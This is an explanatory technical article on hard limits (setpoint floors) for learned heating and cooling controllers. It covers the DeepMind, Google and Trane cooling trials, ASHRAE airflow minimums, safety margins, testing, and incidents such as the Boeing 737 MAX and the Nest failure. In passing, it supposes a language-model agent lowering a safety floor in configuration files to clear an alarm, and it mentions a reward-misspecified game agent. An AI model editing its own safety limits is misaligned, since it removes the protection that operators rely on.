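These are still action constraints. They depend on the current temperature, so the software can enforce them exactly without a forecast. Di Natale and colleagues applied them during and after training. In a simulation of one bedroom, the constraints stopped even an untrained controller from overheating the room. The heating power sometimes oscillated, mainly around noon, when sunshine moved the room's temperature in and out of the range where the limits applied.

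When a learned controller chooses setpoints, the thermostat already does something similar to a state-dependent limit. With a setpoint floor of 17 °C, it calls for heat whenever the room is colder than that. State-dependent limits matter more when the controller bypasses the thermostat and sets a compressor or valve directly. Unlike a constant floor, these limits depend on the room sensor's reading. If the sensor sticks at 20 °C, the minimum power stays at zero however cold the room gets.

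In real plants, a limit can depend on other quantities in complicated ways. Luo and colleagues describe a temperature limit calculated by nesting maximums and minimums of six quantities, some measured and some set by the facility manager. Unlike the limits on heating power, this one applied to a future reading, so the controller needed a forecast to check it.

### The DeepMind, Google and Trane plants

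Luo and colleagues at DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane enforced their limits mainly by filtering candidate actions. Their controller generated many permitted actions and chose among them, rather than proposing one action and correcting it.

At one site, each action included a temperature setpoint for each of three chillers (40 to 52 °F), a pressure setpoint for the chilled water (12.5 to 20 psi), the numbers of pumps and cooling towers to run, and several other values. Even with only four options for each continuous setting, about 10 million combinations were possible.

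The software built the combinations one setting at a time and dropped the options that broke a limit before adding the next setting. This left roughly 100,000 candidates, randomly selected if there were more, that all satisfied the 59 action constraints. Most candidate values were close to the current setting and a few were further away, up to the largest permitted step, so the rate limit was built into the search.

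Ten neural networks then forecast each candidate's energy use and the 24 constrained sensor readings over the next 15 minutes. The software discarded candidates that seemed likely to violate a limit on those readings, with a margin for disagreement between the networks. It then usually chose the candidate with the lowest forecast energy use, again adjusted for disagreement.

This scheme did not work for the number of chillers. Chillers at the plants could not turn on and off more than once every two hours, so switching one off was safe only if the others could handle the load for that long. A 15-minute forecast is too short to establish that, so the team wrote fixed rules for the number of chillers and let the learned model choose the remaining settings.

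The chosen action went to the BMS, which ran its own safety checks. By default, Trane's rule-based controller ran the plant, and the learned controller took over only when an operator flipped a switch. The rule-based controller resumed control automatically if a constraint violation exceeded the tolerance, or if the search produced no action because of a bug or conflicting constraints. Staff on either side could also turn the learned controller off if they disliked its recommendations, and Trane then had to flip the switch again to restore it.

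The three-month live tests alternated the two controllers daily. The team excluded the first two hours after each switch, because the plant was still responding to the previous controller, and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. Rawat assigns the 9% saving to the university campus and the 13% saving to the mixed-use building, following the order in which Luo and colleagues introduce the sites.

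This is stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison because both controllers faced similar weather. Trane's rules had also been tuned before the tests, so Luo and colleagues expect larger savings at an average plant. However, the tests took place between the warm and cool seasons, and savings were smaller in hot weather and at high load. The team also fixed software during the trials and could not test its safety measures one at a time. The results show that a heavily constrained controller can still save energy, but they don't show how much the constraints reduced the savings or which of them prevented a problem.

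### Google's data centres

The design grew out of software that DeepMind and Google built in 2016. It recommended cooling settings to data-centre operators, who made the changes by hand and found this too much work. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe the next version, which sent its commands directly.

Every five minutes, the system collected readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks in the cloud predicted the effects of possible actions. The software discarded actions in which it had low confidence and checked the best remaining one against limits set by the data-centre operators. The control system at the data centre then checked the command against its own list of limits, which could catch errors made by the cloud software or introduced in transmission.

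If the system violated a safety constraint, it switched automatically to a neutral state. A smooth transfer prevented sudden changes in the plant. Conventional rules served as a backup, and operators could take over at any time. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) adds that managers could watch the algorithm's confidence level while it ran.

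Google gave the system a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed and accepted smaller savings. Efficiency, measured as energy used per unit of cooling, was 12% better than the historical level at launch and about 30% better after nine months. Google reported these figures itself and compared them with past performance, so they are weaker evidence than the alternating-day tests with Trane. Gamble and Gao planned to widen the limits as the technology matured.

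It is unclear what runs in Google's data centres today. Data Centre Magazine (2026) still cites the 40% cut in cooling energy that Google reported in 2016, when people were carrying out the recommendations. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites a 2018 critique of that figure's lack of peer review and reproducibility. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) calls the result the industry's best-known benchmark, but warns that reported savings are not always comparable or a good guide to what other operators can achieve.

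According to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, a controller that Zhan and colleagues trained on stored records and described in 2025 achieved savings of 14 to 21% in a production data centre. Meta's *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) says the company trained its controller in a simulator because a policy learned on live equipment might breach service requirements or cause unsafe temperatures. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) proposes evaluating actions in real time on a digital twin, a simulation that follows the state of the real plant.

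*LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid-cooled data centres, sets out a plan for moving a controller from simulation to a live site in stages. The first stages are to build the limits in simulation, test the controller on a small physical cooling rig, and then run it in shadow mode at a data centre, comparing its logged actions with those of the existing control system. The controller would send validated commands to equipment only after these stages, starting under supervision with a non-critical part of the plant.

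## How is the value of a floor chosen and checked?

A badly chosen floor can be useless or harmful. Engineers base the value on health and ventilation standards, the limits of the equipment and experience at the site, then add a margin for errors in measurement and control. Minimum airflow is a well-documented example because ASHRAE, the American Society of Heating, Refrigerating and Air-Conditioning Engineers, publishes minimums for many kinds of room.

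### Published airflow minimums

Engineers often state minimum airflow in air changes per hour (ACH), the volume of air a room receives in an hour divided by the room's volume. A 100 m³ room at 6 ACH receives 600 m³ of air an hour.

For hospitals and clinics, the minimums are in Standard 170, which ASHRAE develops with the American Society for Health Care Engineering (ASHE). ASHRAE (2025) revised parts of its tables in July 2025. They include these values for hospital rooms:

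| Room | Minimum total airflow | Minimum outdoor air | Lower airflow allowed when empty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating room | 20 ACH | 4 ACH | Yes |
| Instrument processing room | 10 ACH | 2 ACH | No |
| Treatment room | 6 ACH | 2 ACH | Yes |
| General examination room | 4 ACH | 2 ACH | Yes |

The floor also depends on the type of building. A general examination room needs 4 ACH in a hospital but only 2 ACH in a general outpatient clinic, so an engineer who reads the wrong table could set the hospital room's minimum at half the required value.

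Standard 170 is voluntary until a government adopts it, and ASHRAE doesn't guarantee that a compliant building is free from risk. The committee also changes its minimums. The minimum for patient rooms fell from 6 air changes per hour (ACH) in the 2008 edition to 4 ACH in the 2013 edition, according to engineer Jeff Boldt in the Better Buildings Alliance's *Ventilation Setbacks for Healthcare Facilities* (2015), the transcript of a US Department of Energy webinar. Boldt also questions the use of air changes, because a higher ceiling raises the required airflow without adding contamination. In his example, raising the ceiling of a small patient room from 8 to 9.5 feet increases the 6 ACH minimum from 120 to 143 cubic feet per minute (57 to 67 litres per second).

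### Laboratories and equipment limits

In July, ASHRAE (2026) added laboratories to Guideline 36, its collection of recommended control sequences for HVAC systems. A guideline has less authority than a standard because ASHRAE seeks but doesn't require consensus on it, and doesn't submit it for approval as an American National Standard. The new text gives example values of 6 air changes per hour (ACH) for an occupied laboratory and 3 ACH for an empty one. Designers often base the actual values on an assessment of the hazards in the room.

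The equipment sets a second minimum. An air valve can't control the flow reliably below a certain rate, its controllable minimum. The guideline therefore calculates the floor on supply air as

floor = max(controllable minimum, ventilation minimum)

Suppose a laboratory has a volume of 180 m³. To keep fumes from leaking into the corridor, the exhaust removes 50 litres per second more than the supply delivers, and the difference flows in from the corridor. At 6 air changes per hour (ACH), the exhaust has to remove 300 litres per second, so the supply minimum is 250. At 3 ACH, the rate for an empty room, the exhaust removes 150 litres per second and the supply delivers 100. If the supply valve can't control flows below 120 litres per second, the floor for the empty room is 120, determined by the valve's limit rather than the hazard assessment.

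### When the room is empty

Hospitals save a lot of energy by reducing airflow in empty operating rooms. According to ASHE's *Evaluate and implement operating room airflow setback*, an operating room may be empty 40% of the time or more. Standard 170 allows the reduction if the room's pressure stays at least 2.5 pascals above that of the surrounding rooms and if the full 20 air changes per hour resume whenever someone uses the room.

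The airflow needed to maintain that pressure depends on how leaky the room is. Boldt gives a range of a couple of hundred to about a thousand cubic feet per minute. In his example, a 4,000-cubic-foot operating room needs about 1,300 cubic feet per minute in use and 400, or 6 air changes per hour (ACH), when empty. ASHE describes two hospitals that designed for 5 ACH.

However, an airflow that holds the pressure may not keep the room sterile. ASHE recommends working with the hospital's infection-control staff to lower the airflow in stages and test whether more dust settles on surfaces. One of its example hospitals planned to run every operating room at 20 ACH for about six months to establish normal infection-control results before lowering the airflow.

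A lower floor for empty rooms also relies on knowing that the room is empty. At one of the Cleveland Clinic's regional hospitals, turning on the surgical lights switched the ventilation to 20 ACH. Facilities director Paul Slebodnik said in the webinar that staff noticed movement in a dark operating room and discovered that surgeons did some eye operations with those lights off. The hospital had to change the system.

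ASHRAE's laboratory sequence lowers the floor only when both the occupancy sensor and the schedule indicate an empty room. Sensors that detect someone standing at a fume hood (a ventilated cabinet for hazardous work) don't count as occupancy sensors, because they would miss a person elsewhere in the room.

The floor also has to rise before the room is needed. The Cleveland Clinic planned to restore 20 ACH half an hour before the first scheduled operation and keep it for 45 minutes after the last one, with a manual override for emergencies. Unscheduled caesarean sections may not allow enough warning, because a room can take several minutes to reach operating conditions. A hospital in ASHE's guidance therefore planned to keep one of its four caesarean rooms at 20 ACH at all times and to start up the next one when staff begin to use that room.

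Energy rules can make the lower floor compulsory. ASHRAE (2025) changed Standard 90.1, its energy standard for buildings, to require reduced airflow in certain empty hospital rooms. HFM Magazine's *ASHRAE Standard 90.1 introduces new energy-saving requirement* reports that the rule is in the 2025 edition and covers operating rooms, procedure rooms and some imaging rooms in states that adopt that edition. To stay ready for emergencies, a hospital may exempt two zones or a quarter of its zones of each type, whichever is greater. A hospital with 20 operating rooms, each its own zone, may exempt five of them.

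A hospital may also have to follow two versions of Standard 170. ASHE lists a 2025 edition, which clarifies when airflow in outpatient rooms may be reduced, but HFM Magazine reports that the US agency for Medicare and Medicaid still enforces the 2008 edition. If the authority responsible for a building hasn't adopted a version that permits the reduction, the energy rule requires only that the ventilation system be able to reduce airflow.

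### Adding a margin

A required minimum usually applies to the room, while a floor applies to the setpoint. Suppose a room must stay at 16 °C or above. Its sensor can read 0.5 °C too high, and the measured temperature can dip 0.8 °C below the setpoint before the heating catches up. The coldest the room can get is then

setpoint − 0.8 − 0.5

To keep the room at 16 °C or above, the floor must be at least 16 + 0.8 + 0.5 = 17.3 °C. If the thermostat accepts only half-degree steps, the floor has to be 17.5 °C, because a floor of 17 °C would let the room fall to 15.7 °C.

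This calculation assumes that both errors reach their worst values together. If the errors are independent, engineers sometimes combine them as √(0.5² + 0.8²), which is about 0.94 °C and lowers the floor to just under 17 °C. That is reasonable for comfort, where occasionally falling below the limit does little harm, but the direct sum is safer when doing so even once can injure someone.

The margin must also cover the coldest place that matters. If the sensor is in the living room and the bedroom is 1.5 °C colder, keeping the bedroom at 16 °C requires a floor of 18.8 °C. A sensor that starts accurate but drifts upward by 0.2 °C a year uses up its 0.5 °C allowance in two and a half years, so someone must recalibrate it before then.

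Airflow errors are usually percentages. Suppose the example laboratory needs 300 litres per second of exhaust, and its flow meter can read 10% too high. ASHRAE's sequence raises its first airflow alarm when the measured flow is 15% away from the setpoint for five minutes, so a smaller shortfall can continue indefinitely without triggering it. To guarantee 300 litres per second despite both errors, the setpoint must be at least 300 × 1.1 / 0.85, or about 388 litres per second, which is 29% above the requirement. A better meter or a tighter alarm would be a cheaper way to get the same protection.

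### Floors that are too high

Margins add up when several people each include their own. Slebodnik described an example from the Cleveland Clinic's operating rooms. The standard required 20 ACH, the designers thought 25 would be better, and the facilities staff set 30 to be cautious. Some rooms were then measured at as high as 35 ACH, 75% more than required. The clinic estimated that going back to the standard would save about $250,000 on its main campus alone.

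In the example laboratory, each extra ACH adds 50 litres per second of airflow. If all of that air comes from outdoors at −10 °C, heating it to 20 °C takes about 1.8 kilowatts. The example house needs 200 watts per degree, so holding it at 19 °C instead of 17.3 °C takes an extra 340 watts, or about 8 kilowatt-hours of heat a day.

A high floor also leaves the controller fewer choices, and several limits together can leave it none. The DeepMind, Google and Trane team had this problem with its cooling plants. Before the live tests, the team and the facility managers drew up a long list of constraints. Luo and colleagues report that managers could easily recognise a violation when they saw one, but had never needed to write down every limit in advance.

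During the tests, the controller sometimes produced no action because the filtering had discarded every candidate. The engineers traced the failures to conflicting constraints and worked with Trane to fix them. Luo and colleagues don't list those constraints, but an invented example shows how reasonable ones can conflict. Suppose three chillers must run, each needs at least 900 gallons of water per minute, and the total flow may not exceed 2,500. Together the chillers need at least 2,700, so no flow setpoint satisfies both limits.

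Other limits were too strict but didn't leave the controller stuck. The team regularly compared the learned controller's decisions with those of the plant's rule-based controller. Several times, the rule-based controller had taken an action that the learned controller would also have chosen if its constraints had allowed it. The team worked with Trane to relax those constraints too.

Engineers can make the same comparison before a floor takes effect by counting how often the old controller went below it. If the controller did so every night for years without trouble, the floor is probably too high or applies at the wrong hours. But a trouble-free record is weak evidence about rare conditions, such as an unusually hard frost.

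### When both directions are dangerous

Raising a heating setpoint from 12 °C to 17.3 °C wastes some fuel at worst, but enforcing a minimum on other settings can injure people.

A floor on laboratory exhaust protects the people inside, because the exhaust carries away fumes. But if the supply air fails and the exhaust keeps running, the pressure in the room drops, and the higher pressure outside makes any door that opens outward harder to open. A difference of 100 pascals puts 200 newtons on a 2 m² door, and someone pushing at the handle has to overcome about half of that, roughly the weight of 10 kilograms. If the software lowers the exhaust, the door opens more easily, but the people inside may breathe fumes.

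ASHRAE's sequence sets off its highest-level alarm when the exhaust exceeds the supply by more than four times the normal difference for one minute. In the example laboratory, this threshold is 200 litres per second. The sequence can then close the fume hoods' sliding windows, which reduces the exhaust to the hoods' own minimum, or open dampers that let in air from elsewhere. It doesn't turn the hoods down further, because that exposes people to some risk and needs approval from the site's safety officials.

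Too little or too much airflow can also do harm in a heated room. If the heating coil fails in winter, extra air cools the room instead of warming it. ASHRAE's sequence therefore keeps airflow at the ventilation minimum unless the supply air is at least 3 °C warmer than the room. During occupied hours it also uses the heating coil to keep the supply air at 10 °C or above, so the required ventilation doesn't bring in very cold air.

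In these cases, a single constant can't be safe under all conditions. Engineers need a ceiling as well as a floor, a rule for when each applies, and often a physical measure such as a relief damper.

### Testing a floor

The most direct test is to replace the learned controller with a script that sends bad values, then read the setpoint back from the equipment. Suppose a thermostat is set to 18 °C, with a floor of 17.5 °C, a ceiling of 23 °C and a rate limit of one degree an hour. A basic set of tests would be:

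| Proposed setpoint | Correct result | Fault the test can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 19 °C | 19 °C | Software changes valid commands |
| 17.4 °C | 17.5 °C | Rounding lets values slip below the floor |
| 12 °C | 17.5 °C | Floor is missing, or its value is wrong |
| −40 °C | Rejected, fallback starts | Software clamps nonsense instead of rejecting it |
| 68 °C | Rejected, fallback starts | Software doesn't detect Fahrenheit values |
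| Not a number | Rejected, fallback starts | Comparison with the floor fails |
| 19 °C, two hours old | Rejected, fallback starts | Software ignores the timestamp |

Engineers should also repeat the 12 °C test just before and just after the floor changes for the night, and once with the network connection cut halfway through.

These tests check the command but not the equipment's response. ASHRAE's laboratory sequence includes override points that let engineers force the supply airflow setpoint to zero, its minimum or its maximum, and force the dampers fully open or closed. ASHRAE warns that forcing the airflow to an extreme can damage the building or its ducts, and recommends opening the room's doors first. Forcing the setpoint to zero also bypasses the floor, so an engineer who forgets to cancel the override leaves the laboratory without supply air. A time limit on each override would prevent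 this.

### Monitoring a floor and changing it

Operators can check a floor in use by measuring how often it binds and how much it raises the proposed setpoint when it does. Suppose one controller makes 24 hourly proposals and six of them are 12 °C, below a floor of 17.5 °C. The floor binds 25% of the time and raises those proposals by 5.5 °C. A second controller with the same floor proposes 17.4 °C in twelve of its 24 proposals, so its floor binds 50% of the time but adds only 0.1 °C. The first controller needs investigating sooner, even though its floor binds half as often, because it may have a broken sensor or a faulty model.

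A long unbroken period at the floor should have its own alarm. No single threshold suits every system, because a heating setpoint may stay at its floor all night in mild weather for good reasons. Engineers can run the system for a few weeks, note the longest normal period and set the alarm threshold somewhat above it. ASHRAE's airflow alarms also take duration into account, along with the size of the deviation. A 30% deviation for five minutes raises a more serious alarm than a 15% one.

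Alarms need accurate measurements to be useful. The Cleveland Clinic checked its operating rooms after hours and found that they didn't always hold their pressure because people restocking them had propped the doors open. The $50 stick-on temperature and humidity sensors disagreed with the building's control system. Many rooms had no continuous airflow measurement, so the clinic relied on an annual report. It planned to add continuous monitoring with alarms as part of lowering night-time airflow, which means the project could improve safety as well as save energy.

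Software can check the floor's value too. ASHRAE's sequence recalculates the maximum airflow from the quantities that determine it and raises an alarm if the result differs from the designer's figure by more than 1%. In the same way, a system that stores the 16 °C requirement and the two error allowances can recalculate the floor as 17.3 °C and flag a file in which someone has typed 7.

Only a few named people should be able to change a floor's value, and the log should record the old and new values, the reason and who approved the change. A temporary change needs an end date, because someone who lowers a floor for a weekend of maintenance can easily forget to raise it again.

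Changes elsewhere in the system can also invalidate a floor or the tests behind it. During the live trials that Luo and colleagues describe, engineers repeatedly changed the software that turned the controller's actions into equipment commands. Such a change could bypass a limit that had passed every earlier test, so the tests need to be repeated. New equipment can change a floor's value. If a new supply valve in the example laboratory can control flows down to 80 litres per second, the floor for the empty room falls from 120 to 100, the value set by the hazard assessment.

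## Why are floors added after incidents?

Suppose the learned controller in the example house holds the setpoint at 12 °C through a January night, and a resident complains the next morning. The operator doesn't yet know why the controller did this, and finding out could take weeks, because a bad comfort weight, an action outside the training data, a stuck sensor and a random experiment can all produce the same setpoint. A floor of 17 °C blocks that setpoint whichever of them caused it, so the operator can add the floor that morning and look for the cause afterwards.

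A floor is also easy to test, because the test doesn't need the learned model.

A resident or facility manager who knows nothing about machine learning can still read "never below 17 °C" and judge whether 17 is the right number. Luo and colleagues designed their cooling controller to plan over a fixed period instead of gradually discounting future energy use, partly because facility managers find a fixed period easier to understand.

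A floor's clarity also helps when an operator has to explain an incident to a regulator. The operator can show the published minimum the floor is based on, the test results, and a log with no commands below the floor since it was added. Showing that a retrained model will never set 12 °C again is much harder, because nobody can test it in every condition it will operate in.

A floor is convenient, but it lets an operator close the incident without finding the cause. If a stuck sensor led to the 12 °C setpoint, it will keep sending the controller false readings, and the setpoint will now stay at the 17 °C floor every night.

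### The alternatives

Retraining may not change how the controller behaves, even when it is quick. The system of Luo and colleagues retrained every day, so a new model would be ready by the next morning. But a month of their data contains about 10,000 examples, one for every five minutes. An hour at a bad setpoint adds 12 examples, or about 0.1% of the month, and so few have little effect on training that minimizes the average error. Engineers could give those examples more weight, but if a sensor was stuck at 20 °C, the room looks comfortable in the records at a setpoint of 12 °C, and retraining on them would make the problem worse.

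Changing the objective addresses the cause more directly, because a better objective removes the incentive to propose 12 °C, which a floor doesn't do. In the earlier cost formula, s = 20 − e / (2w), an energy cost of 1 and a comfort weight of 0.05 gave a best setpoint of 10 °C. Raising the weight to 1/6 moves it to 17 °C. But if the energy cost then doubles, the best setpoint falls to 14 °C, while a 17 °C floor doesn't change. Luo and colleagues found it very hard to obtain specific values for penalties of this kind. A facility manager may know that water above 45 °F is unacceptable without knowing how many kilowatt-hours a one-degree violation is worth.

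The operator could also return to a system in which the controller only gives advice and a person approves each change. Google's data-centre operators found this too much work. The controller in the cooling plants makes a decision every five minutes and sets 12 values each time, so someone would have to approve 288 decisions, or 3,456 values, a day. An hourly thermostat would need only 24 approvals a day, but several would be during the night. Human approval can catch problems that a floor would miss. If a resident has a fever, for example, a carer might reject 18 °C even though the floor allows it.

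Withdrawing the learned controller gives the most protection because it blocks every bad command from that controller, including those that a floor would let through. In the Trane plants, an operator could return to the rule-based controller with one switch. The operator then loses the energy savings and depends on the rule-based controller being sound.

If a repeat of the incident could injure someone, it makes sense to switch off the controller first, then add and test the floor, and switch the controller back on only after finding the cause. If the worst outcome is a cold office, a floor alone is probably enough while the investigation continues.

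### Documented cases

These are good reasons for adding a floor, and they make it plausible that floors commonly follow incidents with learned controllers, but they don't show how often this happens. Ordinary web and news searches turn up no public case in which a learned controller sent equipment an extreme setpoint, harm followed, and the operator responded with a hard limit. Such a case could still be in a recall notice, a regulator's file or a private maintenance log, so the lack of results is weak evidence that none exists.

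A relevant case might appear in the AI Incident Database. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, describes the database as a project that catalogues events in which AI systems harmed people or society. A related entry, *Incident 65*, concerns an OpenAI experiment from December 2016 in which an agent trained by reinforcement learning did not complete a video game as its developers intended. The reward was at fault, as it can be in a heating controller, but the agent controlled no equipment and the entry does not involve setpoints.

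The record is thin partly because few learned controllers have run for long in real buildings. Rawat describes the evidence from commercial cooling as two live field experiments rather than a broad, durable rollout. A cold office also tends to lead to a complaint to the building manager rather than a public investigation.

Another reason is that researchers usually set limits before a trial begins, which may prevent incidents that would otherwise be reported. Luo and colleagues drew up their constraints with facility managers in advance, and the Indiana house had a 17 °C floor.

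Incidents involving conventional automation are better documented, especially in aviation, where investigators publish their findings. The Boeing 737 MAX and Nest thermostat failures are useful analogies, but neither involved a learned controller choosing an extreme setpoint. The Boeing software followed written rules, and the Nest thermostat, although it could learn a household's habits, failed because a bug drained its battery.

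### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed shortly after taking off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, also a 737 MAX, crashed shortly after taking off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 on board. In its review of the aircraft, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2020) traces the dangerous commands to the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), part of the flight control software.

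The 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous model, mounted higher and farther forward. Their size and position would make the control column feel lighter than regulations allow near a stall and in some tight manoeuvres. MCAS corrected the feel by turning the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It acted when a sensor indicated a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

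A false reading from one sensor was enough to activate MCAS. Each command moved the stabilizer by a set amount, regardless of its current position. When a pilot corrected the movement with an electric switch and released the switch, MCAS reset, and five seconds later it could push the nose down again. After several rounds, the stabilizer was so far out of position that the pilots couldn't compensate with the elevators, the tail surfaces that the control column moves.

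MCAS had a limit on each step but no adequate limit on the total. A thermostat with a rate limit and no floor has the same weakness. If the setpoint may fall by one degree an hour, it can go from 20 °C to 12 °C in eight hours without exceeding the limit.

The first response relied on the pilots. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, an FAA emergency directive required crews to follow a revised procedure if the stabilizer moved on its own. The FAA also told Boeing to address the software. The second crash happened about four months later, and the FAA grounded the aircraft within three days.

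The FAA then identified seven problems for Boeing to fix:

| Problem | Repair |
|---|---|
| One false sensor reading could activate MCAS | The software compares two sensors and stops MCAS from using a reading that differs from the other by more than 5.5 degrees |
| MCAS could repeat its command | It can act only once each time the sensors detect a high angle of attack |
| Repeated commands could move the stabilizer too far for pilots to compensate | MCAS stops at a position that leaves the pilots enough control |
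| Crews could not manage the stabilizer and the other effects of the sensor failure | Eight new or revised procedures, and more training |
| The warning that the sensors disagree worked only on aircraft with an optional display | The warning works on every 737 MAX |
| A rare computer fault could also move the stabilizer | The flight control computers monitor each other and shut down erroneous commands |
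| A repair shop miscalibrated a sensor and nobody noticed | An independent check after each repair, and a test of both sensors before each aircraft returned to service |

Only the third repair resembles a floor, because it limits how far the command can go regardless of the sensor readings. The limit varies because the safe stabilizer position depends on the flight conditions. The new directive, as Aviation Today (2020) quotes it, requires the stabilizer to stay where pilots can control pitch "by using only the control column".

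The limit would probably have helped both crews, because it prevents the condition the FAA describes, in which the elevators alone could not counter the stabilizer. It is less clear that the limit by itself would have prevented the crashes, because the crews were also dealing with several other effects of the failed sensor. The FAA required all the repairs together, so the aircraft's return to service doesn't show how well any one of them works alone.

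In November 2020, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) replaced the 2018 directive that had relied on pilot procedures. The review behind it took more than 22 months and 60,000 hours of staff time. A limit may take one line of code, but in a certified aircraft the regulator must also check how it affects everything around it. So the argument that floors are quick to install applies much better to buildings than to aircraft.

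### The Nest thermostat failure

In January 2016, some homes lost their heating because a bug in a software update stopped their Nest thermostats from working. Nest had sent out the update, version 5.1.3, in December, and the bug took about two weeks to appear, according to The Register's *Nest thermostat owners out in the cold after software update cockup* (2016). Nest said that affected thermostats could become unresponsive, or could fail to charge their batteries properly and shut down, as quoted in Green Building Advisor's *Nest Glitch Leaves Some Homeowners Cold*.

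New York Times reporter Nick Bilton was one of the affected customers. In his article, which NDTV republished as *Nest Thermostat Glitch Leaves Users in the Cold*, he describes setting the thermostat to 70 °F (21 °C) and waking at 4 am to a crying baby. The thermostat was off, and the baby's room was at 64 °F (18 °C). Another owner, quoted by Green Building Advisor, woke to a house at 60 °F (about 16 °C).

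The number of homes that lost heat is unclear. Bilton wrote that the fault affected an "untold number" of customers, while *Nest, the Poster Child for the Smart Home, Is Having Relationship Issues* (Higginbotham, 2016) called them a select few. Nest gave no total but said it had fixed the problem for 99.5% of customers.

A setpoint floor would have made no difference in Bilton's house. His setpoint was 21 °C, well above any reasonable floor, but the thermostat had no power and could not act on it.

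Nest thermostats already had a feature that looks better suited to the problem. Six months earlier, Veron (2015), in *New safety software for the Nest Thermostat*, wrote that every Nest thermostat had a Safety Temperature. If the house fell to a temperature the owner had chosen, the thermostat turned on the heat, even when someone had switched the thermostat off. The feature responds to room temperature, so it covers some cases that a limit on the setpoint misses.

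However, the feature could not have kept those two homes comfortable. How-To Geek gives its default value as 40 °F (4 °C), which is meant to stop pipes from freezing. The homes were at 60 °F and 64 °F, so even a working thermostat on the default setting would have left the heating off if only the safety temperature could turn it on. With no heating and an outdoor temperature of 0 °C, the example house would take about 60 hours to cool from 20 °C to 4.4 °C.

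The safety temperature also could not work on a thermostat that had shut down, because it runs on the same device as the normal heating control. A thermostat with a drained battery won't turn on, according to Google's current support pages, so both functions are lost. In 2016, some thermostats only became slow to respond, and Nest's statement does not make clear whether the safety temperature still worked on those.

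The phone alerts added in the 2015 update, which warned owners when the house became dangerously cold, had a similar weakness. Google's *Thermostat safety temperatures* notes that these alerts need a working internet connection, and a thermostat with a low battery turns off its Wi-Fi before it shuts down. The owner can therefore stop receiving alerts while the heating still works, and get no message when it stops.

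A separate frost thermostat with its own power supply could have protected the pipes in these homes, but the owners needed another working thermostat to keep the rooms comfortable. Bilton mentions a San Francisco man who had a similar failure that November and bought a mechanical thermostat for about $25.

In the Nest failure, an existing temperature limit couldn't help. The reports from January 2016 describe a restart procedure and a software fix but no new limit, so the failure isn't an example of a floor added after an incident.

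### Does a floor only prevent the last failure?

One objection to adding floors after incidents is that the next failure will be different. For example, an operator might add a 17 °C floor after a cold night at 12 °C, and the controller might then switch the heating off completely. The floor would not prevent this, because it only limits the temperature setpoint. This scenario is realistic, since the language model in the Yokohama office trial sometimes switched units off. The floor also would not stop the controller from cutting the ventilation or keeping a frail person's flat at 17 °C for weeks.

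A floor blocks a low setpoint regardless of its cause. The next 12 °C setpoint might come from a new model, a broken sensor or a typing mistake in the comfort weight, and the floor would raise it to 17 °C in each case. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* similarly describes the limit on MCAS as a cap on its overall authority "no matter what". One floor therefore covers many causes of failure, but only one kind of harmful command.

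The Boeing review supports both views. The position limit covers any false activation of MCAS, including one caused by an unforeseen sensor fault. But during the review, Boeing and the FAA found that a fault in the flight control computer, for example in a single integrated circuit, could also send the stabilizer a wrong command and move it dangerously. The result would be much like an MCAS failure, but a limit inside MCAS is little use if the computer running it is faulty, so Boeing had to add the separate monitor that lets the computers check each other.

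A floor protects against the same harmful command coming back through the same path, because it acts after whatever went wrong in the model or its inputs. It does not protect against a different harmful command, an acceptable value held for too long, or a fault in the floor's own software or the equipment being controlled. In the Nest failure, a software bug shut down the thermostat, which also disabled its safety temperature.

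An operator can close some of these gaps by listing all the harmful commands after an incident, not just the one that occurred. For the example house, the list would include targets below 17 °C or above 23 °C, which need a clamp; switching the heating off in winter, which needs a rule about when "off" is allowed; and switching the boiler on and off too often, which needs a minimum time between switches. But each new limit needs its own tests and could conflict with the others.

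The list will probably still be incomplete. Even careful operators may not realize they need a limit until the controller does something nobody thought to forbid.

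## What does a floor guarantee about the physical system?

A working floor guarantees that the applied setpoint is never below the floor, because the applied setpoint is the larger of the floor and the learned controller's proposed value.

The floor's guarantee holds whether the model is well trained, badly trained or replaced by an attacker. Tests of the model can't give the same assurance. Suppose engineers test a heating model on 10,000 randomly chosen hours of weather and it never outputs a setpoint below 17 °C. At 95% confidence, this only rules out failure rates above about 3 in 10,000. A thermostat that gets a new setpoint every hour could still receive two or three below 17 °C each year.

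The guarantee holds only if every command passes through the clamp, the clamp is running, the floor's value is right, and the controller can't change that value. A forgotten schedule in the thermostat can bypass the clamp by setting 12 °C at midnight. If the clamp crashes at 6 am and the floor rises from 15 to 17 °C at 7 am, the thermostat keeps its 15 °C setpoint. If someone mistypes the floor as 7 °C, the clamp allows setpoints as low as 7 °C. A language-model agent with permission to edit configuration files could lower the floor while trying to clear an alarm.

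Engineers can check these conditions by inspecting ordinary software and access rights, without understanding the model. Luo and colleagues could guarantee that their controller met its 59 action constraints, but they gave no such guarantee for the plant's temperatures and flows.

### A house that cannot reach its setpoint

The example house in the first section settled below its setpoint on a very cold night because its boiler was too small. The heat model from that section gives the limit for any house. A house stops warming or cooling when the heat coming in equals the heat leaking out. Its temperature then is

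T = T_out + R × Q

A house with a thermal resistance R of 2 °C per kilowatt loses heat two and a half times as fast as the earlier example house. If its heater delivers at most 12 kilowatts and it has no other source of heat, the house can be at most 2 × 12 = 24 °C warmer than the outdoors. During a long spell at −11 °C, it settles at 13 °C, although the floor is 17 °C and the thermostat calls for heat the whole time.

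The floor can keep this house at 17 °C only while the outdoor temperature is −7 °C or higher. When it is −11 °C outside, holding 17 °C would take a 14-kilowatt heater or enough insulation to raise R to about 2.33. Raising the setpoint would not help, because the heater is already running at full power.

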